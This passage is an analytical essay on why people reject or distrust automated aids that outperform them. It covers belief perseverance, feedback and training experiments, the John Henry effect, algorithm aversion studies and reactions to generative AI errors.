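Anderson and colleagues thought that explanations make such beliefs persist. In their first experiment, 60 Stanford students read about two firefighters, one successful and one not, and how each had answered questions about taking risks. For half the students the successful firefighter took more risks, and for the other half he took fewer. Every student wrote an explanation of the pattern. The researchers then admitted to two thirds of the students that they had made up the information and did not know whether risk-taking helped.

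All the students then estimated how often successful and unsuccessful firefighters would choose the risky option. Among those who still thought the cases were real, students who had read about a successful risk-taker gave successful firefighters a figure 52 percentage points higher than unsuccessful ones, while students who had read about a successful cautious man gave them a figure 14 points lower. Among students who had learned that the cases were invented, the figures were 36 points higher and one point lower. The difference between the two groups fell from 66 points to 37, so more than half of it remained. Ten other students, who had read no such evidence, put successful firefighters about 26 points higher, and both groups should have returned to roughly that figure once they learned the cases were invented.

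The researchers suggest this happens because an explanation, once made, no longer depends on the evidence that prompted it. A student who has worked out why firefighters need to act boldly in emergencies still finds the reasoning convincing after learning that the bold firefighter was fictional. In a second experiment, Anderson and colleagues asked only some of the students to write an explanation, and the results also suggested that explaining a pattern helps belief in it survive.

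A student searching 200 slides for soldiers could build up a similar explanation. After spotting a few well-hidden soldiers, they might conclude that they have sharp eyes. If the detector misses a soldier in plain view, they might also decide that it cannot recognise a human shape. The error counts at the end contradict the student's overall judgement but don't disprove these explanations, so the student can still find them persuasive.

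The comparison with the suicide-note experiment is imperfect because Ross and colleagues took away all the evidence for a belief, whereas the student really had spotted those soldiers and seen the detector miss one. The error counts outweigh these memories but don't discredit them. Anderson and colleagues studied fully discredited evidence because the belief should then return to where it started, which gives a clear standard. When new evidence merely counts against a belief, it is usually hard to say how far the belief should move.

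In the soldier experiments, the standard is clear for a different reason, at least if the error counts covered the rewarded trials. The student only had to judge whose list of answers contained fewer errors, not who had sharper eyes. Belief perseverance can explain the choice only if students asked themselves who was the better spotter instead of whose answers would earn more. People do make that kind of substitution, but nobody has shown that these students did.

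Another difficulty is that the students seem to have started with a high opinion of the machine. In one of the experiments, Dzindolet and colleagues asked students how many errors their aid would make on the next 200 slides. Those with an automated aid predicted an average of 14.19 errors, meaning it would be right about 93 percent of the time. Those with a human aid predicted 46.17, or about 77 percent right. If first beliefs tend to persist, this one should have made students more willing to rely on the machine.

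Students could have lost their high opinion of the detector as soon as it made obvious mistakes, then come to believe they were better and kept that belief despite the error counts. This requires them to give up one belief easily and hold firmly to another, and belief perseverance alone does not predict which belief they will keep. To test this, a researcher would need to record what students thought of themselves and the machine before the slides, after the slides and again after the error counts. Perseverance predicts that students' estimates will change too little between the last two measurements.

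The students' written reasons offer some support for persistent belief as an explanation. In one experiment, 23 percent of participants justified their disuse by writing that they trusted the aid less than they trusted themselves. If a student wrote this just after learning that the machine made half as many errors, it would suggest that the error counts had not changed their mind. But a student who had received no counts could write the same thing without resisting any evidence, and Dzindolet and colleagues do not report the figure separately according to what students had learned.

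People could also stay confident in themselves after seeing the counts without having any explanation to support that confidence. Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, tested whether overconfidence makes people reluctant to use a statistical aid. Their participants used five facts about each prospective juror to judge whether that person favoured physician-assisted suicide, and could look at the prediction of an equation that was right 77 percent of the time. Participants in that task, like students in the soldier experiments, might neglect the aid because they had overrated themselves from the start. Such overconfidence would lead to the same choice as belief perseverance, but it does not require the person to have built up a theory during the task.

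Feelings can outlast a correction as well. In a doctoral thesis, Miketta examined experiments in which researchers gave people negative feedback that threatened their self-image. The feedback lowered their well-being and made them more inclined to see hostility in others, and debriefing did not undo these effects. In the same way, a student might still feel like a good spotter after admitting on paper that the machine was better.

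Ross and colleagues found that simply revealing that the scores were false left much of the effect in place, but the mistaken self-images generally disappeared when the researchers also discussed how impressions can persist after their evidence is discredited. Adding this discussion to the soldier experiments would be a good test of whether belief perseverance causes disuse. If it does, telling students about it along with the error counts should lead more of them to choose the machine. It should have no effect on a student who simply thinks it fair to be rewarded for their own score.

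### How far written reasons reveal causes

Students wrote their justifications after they had chosen, and because the experimenter asked for them, which favours reasons that are easy to defend. A student who has just read that the machine made half as many errors would look foolish writing "I am better at this", but can always appeal to fairness. The share of students who trusted themselves more may therefore be higher than the 23 percent who said so, and the counts for moral obligation may include students who thought of fairness only when they had to give a reason.

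In such answers, people would hardly ever write that they kept their own answers out of inertia or because of an illusion of control. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that people see bias in others more readily than in themselves. The participants given false scores in the suicide-note experiment, for example, accepted that the scores meant nothing, so they would not have named them as the reason for their self-ratings. The lack of such statements from the students is therefore no evidence against belief perseverance or the need for control.

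Students' reports were also a poor guide to their choices. The favourable reports about automated aids that Dzindolet and colleagues collected for their 2002 paper would, on their own, have led a reader to predict the wrong result.

Students with a human aid cited obligation more than twice as often as students with an automated aid, so the kind of aid evidently affected the reasons they gave. This comparison is more informative than any single percentage, but it does not show that obligation affected their choices. To test whether fairness causes disuse, an experimenter has to vary how fair the choice seems and see whether people choose differently.

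The percentages also cannot be added up to show how much of the disuse each motive explains. The 71 percent comes from students whose aid was no better than they were, the obligation figures compare two kinds of aid, and the 23 percent describes reasons for disuse. A student could also have had several motives and expressed more than one in a single sentence. "Anything earned should be based on how well I did" might come from fairness, pride, or a refusal to be beaten by a machine. Beck, McKinney and colleagues (2009) tested the last possibility in an experiment, reported in *Effects of Human—Machine Competition on Intent Errors in a Target Detection Task*. They expected people to be less willing to use a machine the more they had personally invested in doing the task without one.

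## Feedback, training and competition with the machine

The students' written reasons could not show whether they had misjudged the machine or had knowingly turned down the better option. In the target detection experiment reported in *Automation Usage Decisions* (2007), Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce instead gave some people a remedy for misjudging the machine, and gave others both that remedy and one for acting against their own judgement. They then compared how often each group disused the machine.

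### Two remedies for two kinds of error

The remedy for appraisal errors was performance feedback. In their 2001 framework, Dzindolet and colleagues cited research showing that people exaggerate their share of a group's work, overestimate how many tasks they can finish in a given time and are overconfident in negotiations. People who similarly overrate their ability to spot soldiers should lower their estimate after seeing a count of their errors. Bliss and colleagues also found in 1995 that telling people how trustworthy an alarm was made them less inclined to ignore it after false alarms.

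To address intent errors, the researchers devised scenario training, which led operators through the reasoning of an optimal decision maker. When every correct answer pays the same, such a decision maker chooses the set of answers likely to contain fewer errors, whether the operator or the machine produced it.

Among operators who received neither feedback nor scenario training, 84 percent disused the machine. Feedback alone reduced this to 55 percent, and feedback combined with scenario training reduced it to 29 percent.

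The researchers classed the disuse that remained after feedback as intent errors. Operators who had seen both error counts had the information to tell which option was better, so those who still chose the worse one must have done so for a reason other than not knowing. Disuse fell further with training, which fits this interpretation because the training taught people how to use the facts.

If the researchers are right, their figures also imply how common misjudgement was without feedback. Suppose 55 percent of people would keep their own answers whatever the facts were, and the other 45 percent would choose whichever option they thought better. Total disuse without feedback was 84 percent, so 29 of those 45, or almost two thirds, must have wrongly thought themselves better than the machine.

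By the same reasoning, training without feedback would reduce the share of people who ignore the facts to 29 percent. If almost two thirds of the remaining 71 percent still misjudged the machine, total disuse would be about 75 percent. Training alone should therefore achieve little, because people who have learned to pick the more accurate option still have to know which one it is. If disuse fell well below 75 percent, the training must have done something besides reducing intent errors.

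The drop from 84 to 55 percent makes the effect of feedback look more certain than it is. In two of the group's earlier studies, 67 and 81 percent of students kept their own answers after learning that the machine was better. The higher figure is close to the 84 percent among people in the 2007 experiment who received no feedback. Differences in the samples, the rewards or how the experimenters presented the counts could explain why the earlier figures are higher than 55 percent, but the gap makes 55 percent a poor estimate of how many people generally reject a machine they know to be better.

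### Whether the 55 percent knew better

An operator can see an error count without believing it. How much doubt would justify keeping their own answers depends on what they would believe without the count. Suppose that, according to the counts, the operator is right 80 percent of the time and the machine 90 percent, but from their impressions of the task alone the operator would have estimated 90 percent for themselves and 70 for the machine. If *d* is the probability that the experimenter invented the counts, keeping their own answers is the better bet when 20*d* is greater than 10(1 − *d*), or when *d* is above one third.

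An operator who would otherwise have thought themselves only five points better than the machine would need more doubt, with *d* above two thirds. Few people are likely to be that suspicious of an experimenter. But a moderately suspicious person with a low opinion of the machine could keep their own answers in good faith, and the researchers would classify this as an intent error.

Expecting to improve is a less convincing excuse. It matters only if the rewarded trials are still to come, and even then the improvement has to be large. Someone who made 40 errors on 200 pictures, when the machine made 20, would have to halve their error rate just to match it, and they have already had those 200 pictures to practise on.

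The 55 percent figure, unlike the earlier, more lopsided results, is close to the even split one would expect if feedback had left people unsure whether they or the machine was better. An operator who had felt superior throughout the task, and then read that the machine had made fewer errors, might have ended up undecided and chosen more or less arbitrarily. That would be an error of appraisal, because the operator gave the error counts too little weight. But the same split would result if equal numbers of operators firmly believed in themselves and in the machine, so we cannot tell from the percentage which kind of operator was typical.

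The drop from 55 to 29 percent gives a rough estimate of how common intent errors were, but only under strong assumptions. If the training eliminated all intent errors and changed nobody's beliefs about the machine, 26 percent of operators had been making intent errors, and the 29 percent who still disused the machine were making appraisal errors. Intent errors were more common than 26 percent if the training eliminated only some of them. They could have been less common if it also persuaded some people that the counts were right.

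There is other evidence that people's use of a machine can differ from their opinion of it. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, 2016), a review of research on trust in machines, describes people who reported high trust in automation and then chose manual control. It also describes people with a heavy workload who relied on a poor machine they did not trust.

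A person who trusts a machine highly but chooses manual control is not necessarily making an intent error, because they may trust themselves even more. The review's example is Lee and Moray's juice plant, where use of the automation depended on how operators' trust in it compared with their trust in themselves. A rating of trust in the machine alone omits their trust in themselves.

Drnec and colleagues concluded that trust is too loosely tied to behaviour to predict it, and proposed studying the decision itself through the physiological signs that accompany it. Response time is a cruder measure but easy to collect. Courtney Cornelius used it in a master's project that Beck supervised, *The Impact of S1 Versus S2 Thinking on Automation Usage Decisions* (2015). S1 (System 1) is fast, automatic thinking, and S2 (System 2) is slow, deliberate thinking. Participants made simulated combat firing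 decisions, some alone and others with the option of taking advice from a machine that never made an error.

People with the machine made fewer errors than people without it. They also answered faster overall, but only because they were faster when they decided correctly; when they decided wrongly, they were slower. This delay is consistent with people feeling torn between the machine's advice and their own view before going with their own. It counts against carelessness as the reason they reject a good machine, since careless answers should be quick.

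Participants who were torn did not necessarily know that they should follow the machine. A participant could spend a long time weighing a glimpse of the target against the machine's advice and sincerely conclude that the machine was wrong this time. The slow errors may also have come from the most confusing scenes, because the machine had already helped people avoid mistakes on the easier ones.

Cornelius also varied the reward for a correct decision, which the early soldier experiments had not done. Participants could earn zero, three or six credit points, and the number had no statistically significant effect on anything measured. This is weak evidence that larger rewards would not reduce disuse, because the points may not have mattered much to participants. The machine also advised on individual decisions, so participants never made a single choice about whether their own record or the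 machine's would determine their whole reward.

### What scenario training may have changed

Scenario training could have lowered disuse by changing what people believed, what they wanted or what they thought the experimenter wanted. Each of these changes would have different consequences outside the laboratory.

Training might change beliefs by leading people to compare their own errors with the machine's. A student who asks only "Am I good at this?" can answer yes and stop there, but one who has practised comparing the two error counts has to acknowledge that their own is higher. In that case, the training would be a more effective form of feedback, and it would have corrected an error of appraisal, though the researchers did not intend it to.

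A change of motive would be closer to what they had in mind. Someone who felt it was more honourable to be paid for their own answers might come to see the choice as an ordinary bet. But this person might return to the old view in a different setting. A radiographer who has learned to treat a choice about coupons as a bet may still feel that reading an X-ray is their own job.

The least encouraging possibility is that the training only produces compliance. It shows people what an ideal decision maker would do, and the experimenter then offers them the same choice. The psychiatrist Martin Orne argued in 1962 that participants try to be helpful and look for clues to what an experiment is about, which he called demand characteristics. An operator could still prefer their own answers after the training but choose the machine because that was clearly the expected response.

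Giving trained people a machine that performs worse than they do would help separate compliance from understanding. The figures of 84, 55 and 29 percent all describe disuse, which falls whenever more people choose the machine for any reason. People who had understood the reasoning would reject an inferior machine, but those who had only learned that they should choose the machine would accept it, and misuse would rise. A private choice some weeks later, with a different task and experimenter, would reduce the pressure to comply and show whether the effect lasted. Neither the 2007 experiment nor the group's 2009 one settles that.

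Even with both remedies, 29 percent of operators disused the machine. Some of them may have had a settled preference for manual control. Lee and Moray found strong individual differences in the juice plant, with some people tending to use manual control and others automation. Training that reduces disuse on average may do little for people who strongly prefer manual control, and an employer would probably notice them most.

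Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) describes a more recent comparison of 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 demographically similar members of the public. The cadets' trust in AI advice matched its quality more closely than the public's did. A military education lasts years, so if it caused the difference, the effects of training can be durable. But West Point selects its cadets, and the qualities it selects for could explain the difference even if the two samples match in age and sex. The comparison therefore doesn't establish the headline's claim that cadets "can be trained" to evaluate AI better.

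### The John Henry effect

In American folklore, John Henry was a railway worker who drove steel drills into rock with a hammer. He raced a steam-powered drill, beat it, and died from the effort.

In their 2009 experiment, Beck, McKinney and colleagues used the term "John Henry effect" to mean an unwillingness to use a machine because one sees it as a competitor. Gary Saretsky had already used the term in educational research in 1972, for members of a control group who work unusually hard because they know they are being compared with people using a new method. Saretsky's effect improves people's performance, but if they have already finished the task, the 2009 effect can only lower their expected reward, because extra effort can no longer change their score.

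The researchers varied how much operators had personally at stake by letting some choose between the machine and themselves, and others between the machine and another person. Operators learned the error counts before choosing. The machine was sometimes better and sometimes worse than the alternative, so the experiment could detect both disuse and misuse. Operators who could rely on themselves disused the machine more and misused it less than those whose alternative was another person.

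The two halves of this result rule out different explanations. If operators had disliked machines in general, both groups should have avoided the machine equally, since both could reject it. But disuse was higher among people choosing between the machine and their own answers, which shows that it mattered whose answers were the alternative. These people might also have been worse at reading the counts, perhaps because thinking about their own score distracted them, but poor reading should have led to more errors of both kinds. Instead they made more errors of disuse and fewer of misuse, which means they leaned more toward their own answers.

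Suppose an operator will hand over a task only to a machine that made at least ten fewer errors than the operator did. If the machine made five fewer, the operator will keep the task, which is disuse. If the machine made five more, the operator would have to misjudge the difference by 15 errors to hand over the task by mistake, whereas someone with no preference for their own answers would have to misjudge it by only slightly more than five. The preference can therefore lead people to reject a better machine, but it also makes them less likely to rely on a worse one. Employers should be confident that the machine is better before they train people out of this preference.

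Operators may have disliked machines despite this result, because a dislike shared by both groups would cancel out when the groups are compared. It would show among the operators who chose between a machine and another person. If those operators were impartial, they should have rejected a better machine about as often as they accepted one that was worse by the same margin.

In the group's 2002 experiments, students disused a machine more than a human aid, which provides a second comparison. To combine the two sets of results, let *m* be how strongly a person favours their own answers over anyone else's, *h* how strongly they favour any human over a machine, and *r* the extra resistance they feel when a machine competes with them personally. All three are in the same unit, such as the expected earnings the person would give up.

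| Choice | Pull away from the second option |
|---|---|
| Oneself or a machine | *m* + *h* + *r* |
| Another person or a machine | *h* |
| Oneself or another person | *m* |

In 2009, people resisted the machine more when the alternative was relying on themselves, so *m* + *r* must be positive. In 2002, students resisted a machine more than another person, so *h* + *r* must be positive. Neither result requires *r* to be above zero, because a moderate liking for one's own answers and a moderate dislike of machines would produce both without rivalry. A liking for one's own answers combined with rivalry would also produce both, without any general dislike of machines. To isolate rivalry, a researcher would have to offer all three choices in one experiment and check whether the pull in the first row exceeds the other two combined.

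"Personal investment" could also cover several of the motives that students had described earlier. People choosing between a machine and a stranger have no work of their own to be rewarded for, so the feeling that they should earn their own coupons matters much less. They also have no memories of spotting a well-hidden soldier to weigh against the stranger's error count. A student who kept their own answers out of fairness, or because they doubted the count of their own errors, would behave just like one who refused to be beaten by a machine. The student who doubted the count would again be making an error of appraisal.

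Experimenters could identify rivalry more easily by varying it directly. They could introduce the same detector to some people as an opponent, with a running score, and to others as a tool that a colleague built to help them. Both groups would have their own answers at stake, so fairness and self-belief should affect them about equally. A John Henry effect would appear as more disuse among people facing an opponent.

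People can turn away from a better machine even when they have no personal investment in the alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people were less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, whether the alternative was their own forecasts or another participant's. This is compatible with the 2009 result, since people can lose confidence in a machine for reasons unrelated to themselves and still resist it more when the alternative is their own score. But pride and competition alone would not explain disuse among people who had no score of their own to defend.

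## Losing faith in a better forecaster after seeing it err

People may also reject a better machine because they have seen it make mistakes. On this account, they expect machines to be nearly perfect, so a few errors destroy their trust, even though they accept larger errors from a person as normal.

### High expectations of machines

Students in one of the soldier experiments expected about 14 errors in 200 slides from a machine and about 46 from a person. Suppose the machine then makes 20 errors and the student makes 40. The machine has made half as many errors as the student, but about six more than students expect of a machine. The student has made about six fewer than students expect of a person. Someone who compared each with expectations would be disappointed in the machine and pleased with the student. (The predictions concerned another person, and students may have expected fewer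 errors from themselves.)

But high expectations alone do not justify rejecting the machine. Suppose a student gives their expectations as much weight as 20 slides of evidence, then sees the machine make 20 errors on 200 slides and the person make 40. Their estimate of the machine's error rate should rise from 7 percent to (1.4 + 20)/220, or about 10 percent. Their estimate of the person's should fall from 23 percent to (4.6 + 40)/220, or about 20 percent. The student should think less of the machine than before but still expect it to make half as many errors as the person. People who reject the machine must either give its errors too much weight or fail to compare it with the alternative.

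Machine errors do have a large effect on trust. In an experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, people supervised a system using an aid that identified faults, and the aid's failures changed their trust more than its correct recommendations did. That is not necessarily a bias, because someone who already expects a machine to be right 93 percent of the time learns little from a correct answer. With the same weighting as before, a first error should raise the student's estimate of the error rate by 4.4 percentage points, while a first correct answer should lower it by only 0.3.

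*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) provides better evidence of bias. In the study, 75 people tried to recognise images they had seen earlier. On each of 40 trials, they gave a first answer, saw an aid's recommendation, gave a final answer and then rated their trust in the aid. Outcome bias, in which people judge advice by how things turned out, influenced how their trust changed. The outcome is a poor guide to the aid's accuracy because people can reach the right answer despite bad advice. A contrast effect, in which people judge one thing by comparing it with another, also influenced their trust.

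### Explained errors and errors on easy tasks

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies with the Fort Sill slides. Students at first considered the automated aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err.

Explaining why the aid might err increased both trust and reliance, even when that trust was unwarranted. Students who know that a detector looks for contrasts, for example, can understand why it might mistake a dark bush for a soldier. The mistake then seems less stupid, but they still don't know how often the detector makes it. Explanations can therefore reduce disuse of a good aid and increase misuse of a bad one, so people also need to know the aid's error rate.

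Errors on easy tasks can damage trust in an automated aid more than errors on difficult ones. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006), in *Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automated Aids*, had people look for targets with an automated aid. In the first experiment, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. In the second, it erred either on difficult trials alone or on both kinds, and its errors were either misses or false alarms. In both experiments, people who had seen the aid fail on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials. They also became more willing to report a target and performed worse overall. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

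These people seem to have judged the aid as they would a person. A person who misses easy targets will usually miss difficult ones too, but a machine might not. In the first experiment, the aid that missed easy targets did not miss difficult ones, so people distrusted it on the difficult targets, where it could have helped them most. Madhavan and colleagues recommended telling operators specifically what an aid can and cannot do, so they can compare its accuracy with their own.

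In the soldier experiments, students could spot the detector's errors most readily on easy slides, so those errors were the most likely to make them distrust it elsewhere.

### Betting on a statistical model

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested the effect of seeing errors by controlling what people saw before they chose a forecaster. In the first study, 361 people in a university laboratory played business school admissions officers. They received facts about real past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted each applicant's percentile rank among classmates on a measure combining grades, classmates' respect and success at work. The researchers told them that "thoughtful analysts" had built a statistical model using the same kinds of facts from the records of hundreds of past students.

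The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group saw 15 of the model's forecasts, each followed by the applicant's true percentile. Another made 15 forecasts of their own and saw the true percentiles. A third made their own forecasts and saw the model's as well, and a control group skipped this stage.

Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts for ten new applicants or on the model's. Each forecast within five percentiles of the applicant's actual rank would earn $1. Collins's *An example data analysis* reanalyses the original data and gives the number of people in each group who chose the model.

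| Forecasts seen before choosing | Chose the model | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59 of 91 | 65% |
| Their own | 57 of 90 | 63% |
| The model's | 23 of 90 | 26% |
| Both | 21 of 90 | 23% |

Seeing the model's errors reduced the share of participants who chose it by more than half, while seeing their own errors made almost no difference to their choices. Yet the model was better. In the paid round, its forecasts missed by an average of 22 percentiles, compared with 27 for the participants' forecasts, and would have earned an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38.

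The soldier experiments offered almost the same all-or-nothing choice, and the wrong choice cost people little in both cases, 40 cents in the forecasting task and about 50 cents in the soldier experiments. The forecasters who saw both sets of forecasts are the closest match to the students in the soldier experiments. 77 percent of them kept their own forecasts, within the range of 67 to 83 percent in the soldier experiments.

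But the forecasters were betting on future forecasts, and they learned the truth case by case. They did not receive totals, so they had to work out for themselves who had done better over 15 applicants. (They also could not adjust the model's forecasts, which makes people more willing to use an algorithm, as Dietvorst (2020) discusses in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*.)

Half the participants in the forecasting study had never seen the model's forecasts, and most of that half chose the model. This gives the study an advantage over the soldier experiments, which had no comparable group. If students who had never watched the detector would also have chosen it, watching it may have put the others off.

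### A smaller effect in the other studies

During practice, 29 of the 90 people who saw both sets of forecasts did at least as well as the model over their 15 applicants, so they had some reason to trust their own forecasts. The other 61 saw the model do better. The test statistic that Dietvorst and colleagues published for these 61 people implies that 19 of them, or 31 percent, chose the model, compared with 64 percent of people who knew only its description and had not seen its forecasts.

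The researchers repeated the experiment with other participants and another task. In Studies 3a and 3b, 410 and 1,036 people recruited online predicted how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. They saw or made ten practice forecasts and then chose whose forecast would determine a single bonus of up to $1. In Study 4, people did the business school task but chose between the model and a participant from Study 1. Each saw exactly what that participant had seen.

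The published test statistics also limit how large the effect could have been in these studies. The table compares people who saw both sets of forecasts with people who saw none of the model's forecasts.

| Study | Extra error in human forecasts during practice | Fall in share choosing the model | Fall among those who saw the model do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: business school, model or oneself | 15% | 41 points | 33 points |
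| 3a: airlines, model or oneself | 97% | at most 13 points | at most 10 points |
| 3b: airlines, model or oneself | 90% | at most 16 points | at most 12 points |
| 4: business school, model or another person | 15% | at most 24 points | at most 17 points |

The first study exaggerates how much seeing a model err usually damages people's faith in it. In Study 3a, the drop among people who saw the model do better was small enough to be due to chance. Dietvorst and colleagues ran Study 3b as a larger repeat because some similar studies before 3a had produced weaker results. Study 3b confirmed the effect but did not show that it is large.

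The effect was smallest in the airline task, where the model's advantage was greatest. People may have forgiven the model's errors more readily there because their own were nearly twice as large. But the airline studies also used different participants and a single paid forecast, so the model's larger advantage may not be the reason.

### Whether people learned the wrong lesson

People who had not seen the model's forecasts greatly overestimated its accuracy. In Study 3b, the control group expected it to predict the ranks of 30.4 of the 50 states exactly (61 percent), but it got 6 right (12 percent). People who had watched the model expected it to get about 15 right. They were correct to lower their expectations, and should have lowered them further. The main objection to calling the loss of faith an error is that people who expect too much of a machine ought to lose some confidence when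 they see what it can do.

However, people had also expected too much of themselves. The control group in Study 3b thought they would get 16.7 ranks exactly right, while people who had made practice forecasts expected 8.4. The true figure was 2.2. Experience thus roughly halved people's estimates for both the model and themselves, leaving the model well ahead. A person who learned equally from both records would have had no reason to switch to their own forecasts.

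The evidence that people forgive human errors is also mixed. When participants gave numerical estimates, they learned from their own mistakes. But in most of the studies their confidence ratings for human forecasts hardly changed, and seeing human errors did not significantly reduce their tendency to choose the human.

The participants' guesses about average error are harder to explain as sensible learning. The control group in Study 3b guessed that the model would miss a state's rank by an average of 5.1 places. During practice it missed by 4.4, slightly better than that guess, so by this measure seeing its forecasts should have improved people's opinion of it. Yet people who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own guessed that it would miss by 6.5. They guessed 8.3 for themselves, which was almost exactly right.

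That pattern did not appear in Study 3a, where the control group guessed 7.5 places for the model and people who had seen both guessed 6.1. The evidence for a bias in learning is therefore mixed, and a few extreme guesses can shift averages like these.

The psychologist Tania Lombrozo suggested in WPSU's *Embrace Your Inner Algorithm* (2015) that people might treat a model's errors as more revealing than a person's because they think the model will keep making them. If people assume that an algorithm follows a simple, fixed rule, they can take an error as evidence that the rule is bad, whereas a person who errs might do better next time. Participants in the forecasting studies rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that people were more willing to use an algorithm when they learned that it could improve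 from its mistakes.

However, expecting to improve was a weak reason for participants to rely on their own forecasts. They received no feedback during the paid round, so they had little chance to learn as they went. The airline studies included only one paid forecast.

People may also care more about small errors than about the difference between large ones. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes experiments in which Dietvorst and Bharti found that the first unit of error bothers people more than the fifth, and the fifth more than the fifteenth. Participants would pay extra for a model that was more likely to be perfect, even when a cheaper one offered the same average performance and expected earnings.

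Suppose a person's displeasure equals the square root of the error. A forecaster that always misses by 4 causes 2 units of displeasure each time. One that is perfect half the time and misses by 12 the other half causes an average of 1.7 units. The person will prefer the second forecaster, even though its average error is 6, compared with 4 for the first.

This could lead people to choose an erratic human over a steady model, but only if they think the human is more likely to be exactly right. Participants in the 2015 studies thought the model was more likely to be exactly right, whatever they had seen beforehand. This also cannot explain the soldier experiments, where every answer was either right or wrong and there were no near misses.

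### Errors by generative AI

Newer AI systems can fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at ones people find hard, the same pattern that undermined trust in the target detection aid. Anthis, Cha and colleagues tested how people react to this pattern in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026). They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written prompts. Depending on the group, the tool failed one, three or five times, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams.

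Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The experimenters drew a price at random. Participants who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, participants do best by bidding exactly what the chance is worth to them. Someone who thinks the tool will succeed 60 percent of the time, for example, should bid 30 cents.

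People who had seen one error bid 27 cents on average, those who had seen three bid 24 cents, and those who had seen five bid 21 cents. More errors reduced use, but not by much. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had observed would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Participants had good reasons not to follow that rate exactly, since they had to write their own prompts and ten attempts are a small sample. Still, these bids don't fit the idea that a few errors are enough to destroy people's trust. The low bids after one error suggest that many participants had doubts about the tool, or about their own ability to use it, that had little to do with its failures.

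The average bid was 23 cents after the tool failed on easy diagrams and 25 cents after it failed on hard ones, which was not a significant difference. Anthis and colleagues had expected a larger gap, partly because two earlier studies had found that people think a system is less accurate when it fails at something easy. They did find signs of an effect on opinions, as people's general expectations of AI changed less favourably after easy errors. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after the tool failed on five easy diagrams than after it failed on five hard ones.

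Familiarity may explain part of the contrast with the 2006 result. People who follow AI may already know that it can fail at simple things, so seeing it happen tells them little. But the experiments also differed in what they measured: Madhavan and colleagues recorded whether people accepted an aid's advice on a target they were judging themselves, while Anthis and colleagues recorded how much people would pay for a tool. Participants in the 2026 experiment could not earn the reward by drawing the diagram themselves, so their bids do not show whether errors make people prefer their own work.

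### Self-reliance without seeing errors

In the first forecasting study, 32 of the 91 people in the control group chose their own forecasts, though they had not seen the model err. Some may have thought they were better forecasters than the model. But in Study 3b, the researchers looked separately at people who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast. Among those who had not seen the model's forecasts, 37 percent still bet on themselves, and seeing the model err raised that share only to 45 percent.

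People's confidence in themselves could also affect their choice, even when what they saw of the model stayed the same. In Study 2, all 206 participants saw both sets of business school forecasts, but the researchers paid them under different rules. Some earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, which is much easier than getting within five. They were less likely to choose the model than people paid under stricter rules. They were about as confident in the model as the others were, but more confident in themselves.

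People chose the model more often in Study 4, where the alternative was another person's forecasts, than in Study 1, where it was their own. Each person in Study 4 had seen the same forecasts and outcomes as a counterpart in Study 1, so the model's errors cannot explain the difference. Dietvorst and colleagues caution against comparing separate experiments, but the difference agrees with the 2009 finding that people resist a machine more when the alternative is themselves. Across all five studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human.

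*An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024), a legal review, treats people's different reactions to human and algorithmic failure as one of several causes of algorithm aversion, along with the desire for control and moral qualms.

This account has the most difficulty explaining the students in the soldier-detection study who were shown the error totals. The detector's total included every error they had seen it make, and it was still half their own. Seeing those errors can explain why a student first thought poorly of the detector, but not why the student would still think so after reading the totals. Either the student's low opinion persisted despite the evidence, which is belief perseverance, or the student accepted that the detector was better and rejected it for some other reason. The forecasters did not have to read such totals, so we cannot tell from their choices which of these happened.

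## Incentives, expertise and a simple decision rule

The students in the soldier experiments typically stood to lose about 50 cents in coupons, and they had no special skill at spotting camouflage. People with more to gain, or who know more about the subject, might make better use of a superior method. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986), in *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, tested both possibilities by giving people a simple rule and telling them how often it was right. In one task they paid some participants for their predictions, and in another they compared more and less knowledgeable people. The paid participants used the rule less and were less accurate than the unpaid ones, and the same was true of the more knowledgeable participants compared with the less knowledgeable.

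### Predicting who won honours

Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, describe a task in which participants saw the grades of 20 students and predicted whether each had won honours. The researchers gave them a simple formula, told them it was right 70 percent of the time and warned them that it was hard to beat. Unpaid participants generally used the formula and got 66 percent right. Those who earned 10 cents a trial tended to abandon it and got 63 percent right.

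Always following the formula would have given about 14 correct predictions out of 20. The unpaid participants averaged about 13.2 and the paid ones 12.6, a difference of little more than half a prediction. If the 10 cents was for each correct prediction, the paid participants earned about 14 cents less than they would have by copying the formula. We can't infer what people would do for a large reward from an experiment with so little money at stake.

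This finding does count against the idea that people neglect a good rule because they aren't motivated to do well. Copying the formula took less effort than thinking about each student and gave better results, so unmotivated people should have copied it from the start. Paying them should not have made them use it less.

Camerer and Hogarth expected many findings that payment hurts performance to be controversial, and suggested that researchers try to replicate them. But they cite one similar result, from a 1990 study by Ashton in which people predicted bond ratings.

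### The cost of making exceptions

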